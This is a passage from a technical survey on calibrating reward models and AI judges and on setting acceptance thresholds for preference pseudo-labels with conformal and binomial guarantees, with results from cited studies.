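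Newer models still need to be tested for calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. These questions have correct answers, so the results may not carry over to preferences.

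As with agreement between repeated verdicts, neither kind of averaging removes a constant bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and use their agreement as the confidence score. If the models differ in their training data or starting weights, they may disagree on unfamiliar answers even when each has a large margin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Halpern and colleagues, who trained several reward functions together so that the share favouring an answer matched the share of annotators who favoured it. A score of 0.6 would then reflect a 60/40 split among annotators.

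The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every model must score every answer. Pan and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for large models during reinforcement learning. They instead use one reward model that predicts a range for each answer's score, with a wide range indicating low confidence. They adjust the ranges using held-out answers with known numerical ratings. A developer whose annotators only picked the better answer doesn't have such ratings and couldn't use the method directly.

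### How well calibrated are trained reward models?

Training on preferences can improve calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen-2.5-32B had a calibration error of 0.267 on RewardBench before reward training. Two versions trained to predict a distribution over quality grades had errors of 0.106 and 0.052, and accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and 91%. The researchers calculated these errors from grades of single answers (bad, normal or good), so the figures don't measure calibration on pairwise labels.

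More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, but not always. Thies and colleagues tested reward models from RewardBench 2, where a model has to find the best of four answers. They turned the four scores into probabilities using an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. The correlation between accuracy and calibration was strongest for safety and for recognising off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can ruin a maths answer, so there are fewer gradual differences in quality for confidence to reflect.

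A reward model can also look badly calibrated because its score is misused. Preference training only fixes differences between scores, so there is no reason to expect the score for a single answer to work as a probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) converted single-answer scores from a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs into probabilities that the answers were correct. The average probability was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct, and the calibration error was 0.455. With 100 labels to recalibrate each method, the same reward model had the best Brier score on two benchmarks built from preference comparisons.

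### New domains and changing answers

A score that is well calibrated on average can be badly calibrated in one domain. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI tested a judge that the company had built from a 27-billion-parameter language model. An added output layer gives probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question, here whether an answer is correct or incorrect. They recalibrated the judge once, on 1,024 maths answers, and applied the same correction to the other domains.

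| Domain | Calibration error before | After correction on maths | Share right among raw scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.084 | 0.048 | 87% |
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 94% |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 76% |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 74% |

A threshold of 0.9 on the raw score would have left error rates of 6% in general knowledge and 26% in code. Agnihotri and Kapoor think the model can't do much better on code without running the code, since some mistakes only appear in a hidden test. The correction from maths helped this judge in every domain, but it worsened results in all four new domains for an ordinary judge that used the same language model's token probabilities. For example, that judge's error on following instructions rose from 0.199 to 0.300.

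For repeated labelling, it also matters whether the prompts or the answers have changed. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested the two separately, and the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research suggesting that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers affect a reward model's calibration differently. A moving-policy loop changes the answers even if the prompts still come from the same source.

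Calibration can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate partway through a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. These models consistently overestimated that likelihood, especially when a weaker model was writing the solution.

There is little evidence on whether a judge stays calibrated while a policy trains on its scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this over 100 training steps on maths problems, using 25,600 answers from a small policy. They had calibrated the company's judge on answers by other models and then left it unchanged. Its calibration error on the policy's answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The two judges differed much less in how well they ranked answers, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.943. The company's judge scored answers slightly too low throughout,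 by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it.

This changed when they trained only on problems that the policy usually got wrong. The judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, although its AUROC was still 0.89. These experiments measure correctness in maths, which is easier to define than preference. A longer run could also give the policy more chance to find the judge's mistakes.

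### Does self-training improve confidence or inflate it?

An experiment with Gemma by He and colleagues is evidence that self-training can improve calibration. After training on human labels alone, Gemma was underconfident, especially for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. After three rounds of self-training, its probabilities were closer to the true frequencies. The probability it gave to the hidden human labels started near 0.5 for most pairs and rose clearly over the three rounds. This rise suggests real improvement, because a model that had only become more confident in its existing choices would have given lower probabilities to the human labels that differed from those choices.

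But training on hard pseudo-labels can also inflate confidence. If people would choose the first answer in 81 of 100 similar pairs, a model that gives that answer a probability of 0.81 on each pair is calibrated. Pseudo-labelling then marks the first answer as the winner on all 100 pairs, so the 19 exceptions disappear from the training data. A model that fits these labels well will move its probabilities towards 1. This shift can correct an underconfident model such as Gemma, but it makes calibration worse for a model that is already calibrated or overconfident.

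Human labels in the training data counteract the push because they still contain the exceptions. In the third round, they made up about 43% of Gemma's training data and about 12% of Llama's, so Gemma's calibration curves are weak evidence about Llama's calibration.

Overconfidence can arise even when the training signal is accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and argues that rewarding whole answers as right or wrong inherently produces overconfidence. Training pushes probabilities on the training examples to extremes, and similar inputs then get extreme probabilities too, including some where the answer is wrong.

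Ranking can still improve during such training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, scored maths solutions by the probability a model gave to the final answer. With this score, Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct solution out of ten for 27% of problems, and for 39% after two rounds of training on its own solutions. However, the researchers used known answers to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones for training, a check that a model labelling its own preference pairs does not have.

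A developer therefore can't assume either effect. After each round, they need to measure confidence again on human-labelled pairs the model has not trained on.

### Recalibration

Recalibration changes the scores so that they match the observed error rates, usually without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a number $T$:

$$g_T(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

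A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of nine to one. With $T=2$, the odds become three to one and the score falls to 0.75. For a reward model, this is the same as dividing the margin by two before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of human labels.

Platt scaling is similar but fits a slope and a constant. *WildReward* (2026) applied it to a reward model's margins, fitting on half of a benchmark's pairs and testing on the other half. Both methods rank the labels in the same order as before if the slope is positive, so neither changes which labels can pass at a given error rate.

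Binning replaces every score in a bin with the share of labels in that bin that are correct. In the ten-pair example, the top three labels would all get 0.67. Binning assumes nothing about the shape of the error, but it creates ties, so a threshold can no longer separate labels within a bin.

A correction may fail when the data change. Afrin and Shihab asked eight open models, acting as judges, to state the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains ranging from maths to summaries. They fitted a correction on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on another, over 448 combinations of judge, fitting domain and test domain. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling in 13%. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain worsened it in 9%. Four stronger judges had better scores before correction, and a Platt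 correction from another domain worsened their scores in 55% of cases.

A developer who makes no assumptions about the new domain needs some labels from it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary domains that look identical without labels. Answers are correct with probability 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. A method that uses no labels must give the same score in both, so its score is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

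Recalibration also changes how many answers pass a preset threshold. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a score of at least 0.5, Platt scaling cut the acceptance rate from 74% to 37%. A developer who recalibrates the scores has to set the threshold again.

### The limit for an individual pair

Even unlimited labels from the right domain aren't enough to determine the preference probability of each individual pair, which is the share of people who would choose the first answer in that pair. In 2020, Rina Foygel Barber and, separately, Chirag Gupta, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proved that if pairs practically never repeat, no method can give informative intervals for this probability without further assumptions.

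Two imaginary populations show why. In one, 70% of people would choose the first answer for any given pair. In the other, everyone agrees on every pair, choosing the first answer in a random 70% of pairs and the second in the rest. If annotators label each pair only once, no method can tell the populations apart, because in both cases 70% of the labels favour the first answer and nothing else distinguishes the pairs.

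Suppose a method is guaranteed to produce intervals that contain the true probability for at least 90% of new pairs in any population. In the second population, the true probability is 1 for 70% of pairs and 0 for the other 30%, and the method can't distinguish the two kinds. If every interval contained 1 but not 0, only 70% of pairs would be covered. To reach 90%, at least two-thirds of the intervals must run all the way from 0 to 1. The data from the first population look the same, so the method must give equally wide intervals there. More labels don't help, because the new pairs are still unlabelled.

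This limit can be avoided with further assumptions. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds and scores change smoothly between similar answers, labels for other pairs help predict the label for a new pair. Pan and colleagues prove that their ranges become reliable for individual answers as the calibration data grow, but they assume that the model's predicted distribution converges to the true one. The proof doesn't apply if the model keeps a bias towards long answers.

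A developer can estimate averages over groups of pairs without such assumptions. If annotators label 100 randomly chosen pairs from a bin that the developer fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives the share of correct labels in the whole bin to within 14 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 1,000 labels, the margin is about 4 points. The pseudo-labels above a threshold also form such a group, so a developer can bound their error rate without knowing the preference probability of any single pair.

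## Choosing what to guarantee, and against whose judgment

Before setting an acceptance threshold from human labels, a developer must choose which error rate to limit. Split conformal prediction, the standard conformal method, limits how often a set of possible labels leaves out the human label. This is a poor target for labelling because a set containing both possible labels always includes the human one but gives no way to choose between them. But its proof is short, and methods that limit the error among accepted labels rely on the same comparison between calibration pairs and a new pair.

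### How split conformal prediction works

For each new pair, the method returns a prediction set, which contains the labels it can't rule out. It needs a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label fits the model's prediction badly. With a preference model, a simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$s(x,y)=1-p(y\mid x)$$

If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.8, label A scores 0.2 and label B scores 0.8. The steps are:

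1. Train the model on data that excludes the calibration set.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration pairs, compute the score of the human label.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and take the score at position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat q$. If $k=n+1$, the list has no such score and the cut-off is infinite.
5. For a new pair, put every label with a score of at most $\hat q$ in the set.

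If the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, the set contains the human label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however bad the model is. The proof looks at the score of the new pair's human label, which the developer doesn't know. Adding it to the calibration scores gives $n+1$ scores. The model trained on none of these pairs, so the scores are exchangeable too, and without ties the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is at or below the cut-off exactly when its rank is at most $k$. Therefore

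$$P(\text{set contains the human label})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage with $n$ calibration pairs exceeds the target by less than $1/(n+1)$, so with 1,000 pairs a 90% target gives coverage between 90% and 90.1%.

The argument no longer holds if the model trains on the calibration pairs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that it also fails if the developer uses the same pairs to choose between two models and then to compute the cut-off.

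### Prediction sets for a preference pair

A preference pair has only four possible prediction sets: A, B, both or neither. Suppose the ten invented pairs from the first section are the calibration set, and their human labels have scores of 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.17, 0.21, 0.34, 0.53, 0.58, 0.72 and 0.91. The table shows what happens to new pairs at four coverage targets.

| Coverage target | Position $k$ | Cut-off | New pairs that get a single label | All other new pairs |
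|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11 | infinite | none | both |
| 90% | 10 | 0.91 | confidence above 0.91 | both |
| 80% | 9 | 0.72 | confidence above 0.72 | both |
| 50% | 6 | 0.34 | confidence of 0.66 or more | neither |

At 90%, for example, the set includes any label the model gives a probability of at least 0.09. It therefore includes both labels unless the model gives one of them a probability above 0.91.

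*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds sets like these for preference data. It scores each label by the negative logarithm of the probability that a DPO-trained policy implies for it. This score ranks labels in the same order as one minus the probability, so the two scores give identical sets for the same policy.

### Why 90% coverage can leave 20% of the labels wrong

Suppose a developer applies a 90% target to 1,000 new pairs, and 900 of the sets contain the human label. Half of the sets contain both labels and so can't miss, which puts all 100 misses in the other 500 sets. If each of those sets contains a single label, the developer has 500 usable pseudo-labels, of which 100 are wrong. The accepted-label error is 20%, twice the miss rate across all 1,000 pairs.

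More generally, if a share $u$ of pairs gets a single label and no set is empty, a miss rate of $\alpha$ means that a share $\alpha/u$ of the accepted labels are wrong. With a 10% miss rate and single labels for a quarter of the pairs, 40% of the accepted labels would be wrong. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) likewise write that the coverage of prediction sets does not carry over to the units a developer selects. Their paper is about selecting trustworthy outputs of AI models, such as X-ray reports that match an expert's.

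Raising the coverage target doesn't solve this directly. For a 10% error on half the pairs, the developer would need 95% coverage, but a higher target also lowers $u$ by turning some single labels into "both". For choices among several answers, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses a conformal step to produce a shortlist, then a separate test to decide whether one answer on it is reliable enough to certify. With only two answers, a shortlist of two rules nothing out, so the developer may as well limit the error among accepted labels from the start.

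### Three ways to define the error

Let $R$ be the number of labels that a developer accepts in a batch and $V$ the number of those that are wrong. Both vary with the calibration set and the new pairs. One possible target is the ratio of their expectations:

$$\frac{E[V]}{E[R]}\le\alpha$$

For a fixed threshold, this is the probability that a label is wrong given that the developer accepts it. Badshah and colleagues use this target and call it the false discovery rate, but statisticians usually call it the marginal false discovery rate. They reserve the shorter name for the expected ratio:

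$$E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]\le\alpha$$

Here a batch with no accepted labels counts as having no error. Gui and colleagues use this version. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, under the name "false labeling rate".

The ratio of expectations and the expected ratio can differ a lot when the number of accepted labels varies. Suppose a method accepts nothing in half of all batches, and in the other half accepts 100 labels with 20 wrong. The ratio of expectations is 10/50, or 20%. The expected ratio is the average of 0% and 20%, or 10%. The expected ratio can also be the larger of the two. If half the batches have 10 accepted labels with 5 wrong and the other half have 990 with 45 wrong, the ratio of expectations is 5% and the expected ratio is about 27%.

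The ratio of expectations suits a developer who pools labels from many batches into one training set, because each label counts equally. If this ratio is at most 10% in every batch, it is also at most 10% in the combined data. A bound on the expected ratio may not hold after pooling, as Huang and colleagues note. In the example where half the batches are empty, each batch has an expected ratio of 10%. Pooling two independent batches gives data that are empty only a quarter of the time and have 20% errors otherwise, so the expected ratio rises to 15%.

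The expected ratio is better when each batch stands alone, for instance when every customer gets a separately trained model, because a small batch with many errors then matters as much as a large one. Gui and colleagues give another argument for it. If every pseudo-label were wrong, any method that ever accepted one would have a ratio of expectations of 100%, while the expected ratio could stay low as long as the method rarely accepted anything. A preference model that is right on most pairs is far from this case. If the developer always accepts thousands of labels, the two definitions give almost the same number.

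*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) instead limits the error over the whole dataset. Experts label every item on which the model is too uncertain, and their labels count as correct. This fits a developer who trains on all the pairs and can pay for human labels on those the model doesn't label. If the model labels half of 100,000 pairs, human labels for the other half cost at least $50,000 at a dollar each.

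A limit on the error rate across the whole dataset allows a higher error rate among the model's own labels. With a limit of 5%, up to 10% of those labels can be wrong if the model labels half the data, and up to 50% if it labels a tenth. Huang and colleagues ran the method of Candès and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with a limit of 10% on the whole dataset. Of the labels that came from the model, 18.5% were wrong. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which does not cover the model's labels separately.

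The whole-dataset error has a mathematical advantage because it can only rise as the developer accepts more labels, whereas the accepted-label error can rise or fall, as in the ten-pair table. Candès and colleagues also need no assumption about where the data came from, because they treat the dataset as fixed and the only randomness is in which items they choose for experts to check. But in the self-training loops described earlier, developers set the rejected pairs aside. No human labels then dilute the errors, so the accepted-label error is the one to limit.

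### On average, or for nearly every calibration set

The developer also has to choose between a guarantee that holds in expectation and one that holds with high probability. The table shows which works offer each, and the next section describes how their different algorithms set the threshold.

| What the guarantee limits | In expectation | With high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that miss the human label | Split conformal prediction | Split conformal prediction with a stricter cut-off |
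| Wrong labels among those accepted | Badshah and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Gui and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
| Wrong labels in the whole dataset | – | Candès and colleagues |

A guarantee in expectation averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but they draw only one. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that when the calibration set is large and there are no ties, split conformal prediction falls short of its coverage target for about half of the possible draws.

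How far it misses depends on the size of the calibration set. If the pairs are independent draws and the scores have no ties, coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{coverage}\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k)$$

For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 4 percentage points with 50 calibration pairs and 0.9 points with 1,000. A developer can get a high-probability guarantee by moving the cut-off further up the list of scores. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, they would take the 49th of 50 scores instead of the 46th, or roughly the 916th of 1,000 instead of the 901st.

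Huang and colleagues measured the same effect for accepted labels. A language model answered multiple-choice exam questions, and they selected answers with a target error of 10%, repeating the procedure 1,000 times. The error among the selected answers exceeded 10% in 42% of runs with 10 calibration questions and in 48% with 1,000. But the larger set made the overshoots much smaller. The error rate that only a tenth of runs exceeded fell from 21.4% to 11.4%.

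A guarantee in expectation may be enough for a company that runs hundreds of separate labelling jobs. A high-probability guarantee better suits a developer who sets one threshold to train one important model, because there are no other runs to offset a bad draw. The developer will accept fewer labels under this guarantee, because the threshold has to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The Beta calculation also requires independent draws, while the guarantee in expectation requires only exchangeability. A random sample from a much larger pool is close enough to independent.

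### Topics and users that an average can hide

Suppose 80% of the accepted labels concern everyday questions and 5% of those are wrong, while 20% concern law and 30% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%. A developer who aims for 10% and checks only the overall rate would train on legal preferences with three times the intended error rate.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the overall error on exam questions below 10%, but the error in machine learning, one of three subjects they examined, was above that limit. When they calibrated each subject separately, the error stayed within the limit in all three.

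A guarantee for every individual pair would be ideal, but no distribution-free method can provide one when pairs practically never repeat. For any new pair, let $a$ be the probability, over possible calibration sets, that the method accepts label A, and let $b$ be the probability that it accepts label B. The calibration set contains no copy of this pair, so $a$ and $b$ are the same whichever answer people prefer. The probability of error given acceptance is $a/(a+b)$ if everyone prefers B, and $b/(a+b)$ if everyone prefers A. Either case could apply, so the method has to keep both fractions at or below 10%, but they add up to 100%. It can therefore meet the guarantee only by never accepting a label for this pair, and the same argument holds for every other pair.

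Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every pair is possible but almost useless. The set would have to contain A at least 90% of the time in case people prefer A, and B at least 90% of the time in case they prefer B, so it would contain both at least 80% of the time.

Groups are a workable compromise. The developer divides the pairs by topic, for example, and sets a separate threshold for each topic using that topic's calibration pairs. The developer must define the groups before looking at the calibration labels and be able to tell which group a new pair belongs to. It is easy to identify a prompt's topic, but harder to identify the age or country of the user who wrote it.

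Guaranteeing accuracy separately for each topic takes many more human labels. Even if every accepted calibration label is right, a developer needs 29 of them to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 10%, since $0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$. If the threshold accepts 40% of pairs, that takes about 73 human labels. With twenty topics and the same 95% confidence for all of them together, each topic needs 57 accepted labels with no errors. At the same acceptance rate, the total is about 2,850 human labels, and more when some accepted labels are wrong. Separate thresholds can also leave a hard topic with few or no accepted labels, so the trained model learns less about it.

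A single confidence threshold also wastes human labels when scores mean different things in different groups. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model is always wrong but confident in one group, and always right but uncertain in the other. Experts then label nearly all of the second group, where the model's labels were already correct. Candès and colleagues propose using a small set of expert labels to recalibrate the scores within groups, which may overlap.

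### Which pairs the human labels represent

All these guarantees concern disagreement with human labels, so they hold only for the kinds of pairs and judgments in the calibration set. Drawing that set at random from the pool makes its pairs representative for the first round of labelling, but not for later rounds (see the first section). Gui and colleagues note that drawing without replacement is enough for exchangeability. The prompts can be as varied as the developer likes, and the pool itself doesn't have to be a random sample.

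Calibrating on an existing public dataset saves money but doesn't provide this assurance. Huang and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on ordinary photographs, with a target error of 10%, and then applied it to artificially brightened ones. The error among accepted labels was about 11.7% on the brightened photographs and 9.9% on ordinary ones. The excess over the target was small, but no theorem limits how large it could be with other data.

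Dropping ties can make a random sample unrepresentative of the pairs the model will label. Badshah and colleagues, following Jung and colleagues, drop pairs that annotators called a tie. In a benchmark, this only limits the evaluation to pairs where annotators had a preference. In a real pool, the developer doesn't know which unlabelled pairs people would call ties, so the model labels those too. Suppose 20% of the accepted pairs are ties and 10% of the labels on the rest are wrong. If a label on a tie counts as an error, the total error rate is 28%. The same problem arises if annotators may skip difficult pairs and the developer drops the skipped ones.

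A developer can keep ties in the calibration set and count any pseudo-label on them as wrong. The guarantee then covers the whole pool, but fewer labels pass. Jung and colleagues tested their method on Auto-J, a benchmark that includes ties. Without a threshold, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on only 63.2% of pairs, which they think may be due to the ties. With a target of 80% agreement, their method accepted 42.6% of the pairs, compared with nearly 80% on chat answers without ties.

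### One annotator or a majority

Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A in a certain pair, and the model labels the pair A. If a single annotator provides the human label, the model's label has a 30% chance of counting as wrong. If the human label is the majority vote of five annotators, the chance is about 16%. The chance differs only because the definition of "correct" has changed, since the pseudo-label and people's preferences are the same in both cases.

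Jung and colleagues use the majority label where a dataset has several annotations per pair, but two of their benchmarks have only one. When judged against a single annotator's label, even a model that always picked the more popular answer would have an error rate equal to the average share of people in the minority. No threshold can meet a 10% error target on pairs where people split 70 to 30.

A good confidence score should therefore lead an AI judge to decline such pairs. To test theirs, Jung and colleagues collected judgments from three to five people on each of 600 pairs of chat answers. On average, the majority answer had 90.2% of the votes on pairs that the AI judges accepted and 81.5% on pairs that they declined, a statistically significant difference. Accepted and declined pairs did not differ significantly in how similar the two answers were in length or wording, so the judges don't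 seem to have relied on those features.

Both percentages overstate agreement, because a majority of three people is always at least 67%. If everyone chose at random, the majority would average 75% of the votes with three annotators and 69% with four or five, so 81.5% is not far above chance. It still suggests that many of the declined pairs had an answer that most people preferred but that the judges couldn't identify with enough confidence.

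### Mistakes in the human labels

Annotators also make slips, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Let $e$ be the true share of accepted labels that are wrong, and suppose each human label is flipped by accident with probability $\eta$, regardless of the pair or the model's label. The measured error is then

$$m=e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+e(1-2\eta).$$

If the model's true error is 5% and annotators slip at random on 8% of pairs, the measured error is 12.2%. Random slips make the guarantee stricter than it looks, as long as the model is right more often than not. At the same slip rate, holding the measured error to 10% would hold the true error to about 2.4%. But if annotators slip on more than 10% of pairs, no threshold can meet a 10% target, even with a perfect model.

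When annotators make the same mistakes as the model, the measured error is too low. Suppose 15 of 100 accepted labels favour a longer answer that a careful reader would reject. If hurried annotators make the same mistake on 10 of those pairs and no others, the measured error is 5% instead of 15%. More annotators of the same kind wouldn't help, because most would share the bias. The developer could ask experts to recheck a random sample of the calibration set, including pairs on which the model and the annotator agree.

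Neither kind of mistake invalidates the proofs. If the same annotators would have judged the new pairs in the same way, the guarantee correctly limits disagreement with the labels they would have given. The developer needs an assumption about the annotators only when interpreting those labels as the truth.

Liu, Xu and colleagues need a stronger assumption because they want to cover the difference in reward behind a preference, which nobody observes. They start with a conformal set for the label and keep every reward difference that would produce a label in that set often enough under the Bradley-Terry formula. With 95% coverage for labels and a 90% target for reward differences, a set that contains only A becomes the claim that A's reward is at least as high as B's. The label guarantee is distribution-free, but the reward guarantee also requires the Bradley-Terry formula to be right. If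 the formula's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average, the limit on misses doubles from 10% to 20%.

### What "correct" means when people disagree

For the purposes of a guarantee, a pseudo-label is correct if it matches the label that the developer's procedure would have produced. The developer has to specify that procedure, including who the annotators are, how many judge each pair and what happens to ties. A majority label suits an assistant that gives everyone the same answer, but it can hide a consistent minority. If 70% of users always prefer brief answers and 30% always prefer detailed ones, a model that favours brief answers can always match the majority vote of a large panel while being wrong every time for the minority. Separate calibration sets for the two groups would reveal this, but only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to.

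Majority labels also use up the annotation budget faster. A thousand judgments can cover 1,000 pairs once or 200 pairs five times. If the threshold accepts 40% of pairs, the developer has 400 or 80 accepted calibration labels, respectively. For an error rate near 10%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.5 percentage points with 400 labels and 3.4 with 80. Five votes per pair are worth this loss of precision if much of the measured disagreement comes from pairs on which people are split. If people mostly agree and the model is wrong, it is better to collect single labels on more pairs.

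## Setting the acceptance threshold from human labels

Suppose a developer has 500 calibration pairs and wants at most 10% of the accepted labels to be wrong. At one threshold, the developer accepts the preference model's labels on 210 of these pairs, and 20 of those labels disagree with the human label. The measured error is 9.5%, which is below the target. But if the true error at this threshold were 10%, the developer would still see 20 or fewer errors about 47% of the time. A guarantee therefore needs a margin between the measured error and the target. The published procedures differ in the size of that margin and in how they search for a threshold.

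### An exact binomial bound

If the calibration pairs are independent draws, the number of wrong labels among those accepted at a fixed threshold follows a binomial distribution. Jung and colleagues use this to compute the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few mistakes:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda)=\sup\bigl\{R : P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n_\lambda,R)\le k_\lambda\bigr)\ge\delta\bigr\}$$

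Here $\lambda$ is the threshold, $n_\lambda$ is the number of calibration labels it accepts, and $k_\lambda$ is the number of those that are wrong. The developer chooses $\delta$, the share of possible calibration sets for which the guarantee may fail. With 20 errors among 210 labels and $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound is about 12.7%, which is above the 10% target, so the threshold fails. It would pass with 15 or fewer errors.

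The formula is simplest when none of the accepted labels is wrong. A model with true error $\alpha$ gets $n$ labels right in a row with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the threshold passes if

$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

For a 5% target and $\delta=0.1$, this gives 44.9, so the developer needs 45 accepted labels with no errors. A 10% target requires 22 and a 1% target requires 230.

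The bound covers one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tests many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes may be keeping one that passed by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order:

1. List the thresholds from strictest to loosest without looking at the calibration labels.
2. Compute the upper bound $\hat R^+$ for the strictest threshold.
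3. If the bound is at most the target $\alpha$, move to the next looser threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure.
4. Use the last threshold that passed. If the first one failed, accept nothing.

In symbols, the chosen threshold is

$$\hat\lambda=\inf\bigl\{\lambda : \hat R^+(\lambda')\le\alpha\ \text{ for all } \lambda'\ge\lambda\bigr\}.$$

The order helps because the search can end at a threshold whose true error is above the target only if it accepts the strictest such threshold on the list. The bound for a single threshold limits the probability of that to $\delta$, so the developer can test as many thresholds as they like at the full $\delta$. This reasoning comes from fixed-sequence testing, which Peter Bauer described for clinical trials in 1991. Jung and colleagues cite it, but their proof bounds the error at one threshold and then substitutes the chosen threshold without explaining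 why that is valid.

They also remark that the error tends to rise as the threshold loosens, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this. If the error rises and then falls again, the search may stop too early and accept fewer labels than it could have.

Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example of a first threshold to test, but a threshold that strict may accept only a few calibration labels. With a 10% target and $\delta=0.1$, any threshold that accepts fewer than 22 will fail, and the search would end there. A developer can instead start at the threshold where the model accepts, say, 10% of the unlabelled pool. That threshold would accept about 50 of the 500 calibration pairs and would still pass with one error among them.

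The method derives from selection with guaranteed risk, which Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv published in 2017. Their method also bounds the error rate among accepted predictions, but it divides $\delta$ among the tests to guard against passing one by chance. With ten tests and a total $\delta$ of 0.1, each test gets 0.01, and certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 90 accepted labels without a mistake, instead of the 45 needed at 0.1.

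### A cascade of cheap and expensive judges

A label that a cheap AI judge declines can go to a more expensive one. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in that order, each with its own threshold:

1. Divide $\delta$ by the number of judges.
2. Set the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration set with the strict-to-loose search.
3. Remove the calibration pairs that this judge accepts.
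4. Set the next judge's threshold on the remaining pairs, and continue to the last judge.
5. For each new pair, use the first judge whose confidence reaches its threshold. If none does, leave the pair unlabelled.

The error rate among all accepted labels is a weighted average of the judges' separate error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Each judge's error rate exceeds the target with probability at most $\delta/3$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $\delta$. Dividing $\delta$ by three makes each test harder to pass. At a 10% target, each judge needs 33 error-free accepted labels instead of 22, and the later judges have fewer calibration pairs.

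### How often fixed thresholds miss the target

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on summaries from TL;DR and chat answers from ChatArena. They split each dataset at random 1,000 times, with 500 pairs for calibration and $\delta=0.1$, and counted how often agreement with human labels on the remaining pairs reached the target. They compared the cascade with thresholds set equal to the target, such as 0.9 for 90% agreement. They also tried the loosest threshold whose measured error on the calibration set was below the limit, with no margin for chance.

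| Data and target | Judge and threshold | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% agreement | GPT-4-turbo, fixed | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | Three judges, fixed | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| | GPT-4-turbo, measured error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Three judges, calibrated | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena, 85% agreement | GPT-4-turbo, fixed | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | Three judges, fixed | 79.7% | 0.3% |
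| | GPT-4-turbo, measured error | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Three judges, calibrated | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The fixed threshold with GPT-4-turbo met the target in 42.0% of splits on one dataset and in almost none on the other. Without human labels, a developer couldn't have known which case applied. Relying on the measured error met the target about half the time, as expected when the true error at the chosen threshold is close to the limit. The calibrated cascade met it in 90.8% and 91.0% of splits, just above the 90% that $\delta=0.1$ guarantees.

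On TL;DR, the cascade with a margin for chance accepted only two percentage points fewer pairs than GPT-4-turbo without one, and on ChatArena it accepted slightly more. These comparisons also change the judges, so they don't isolate how much the margin reduces acceptance.

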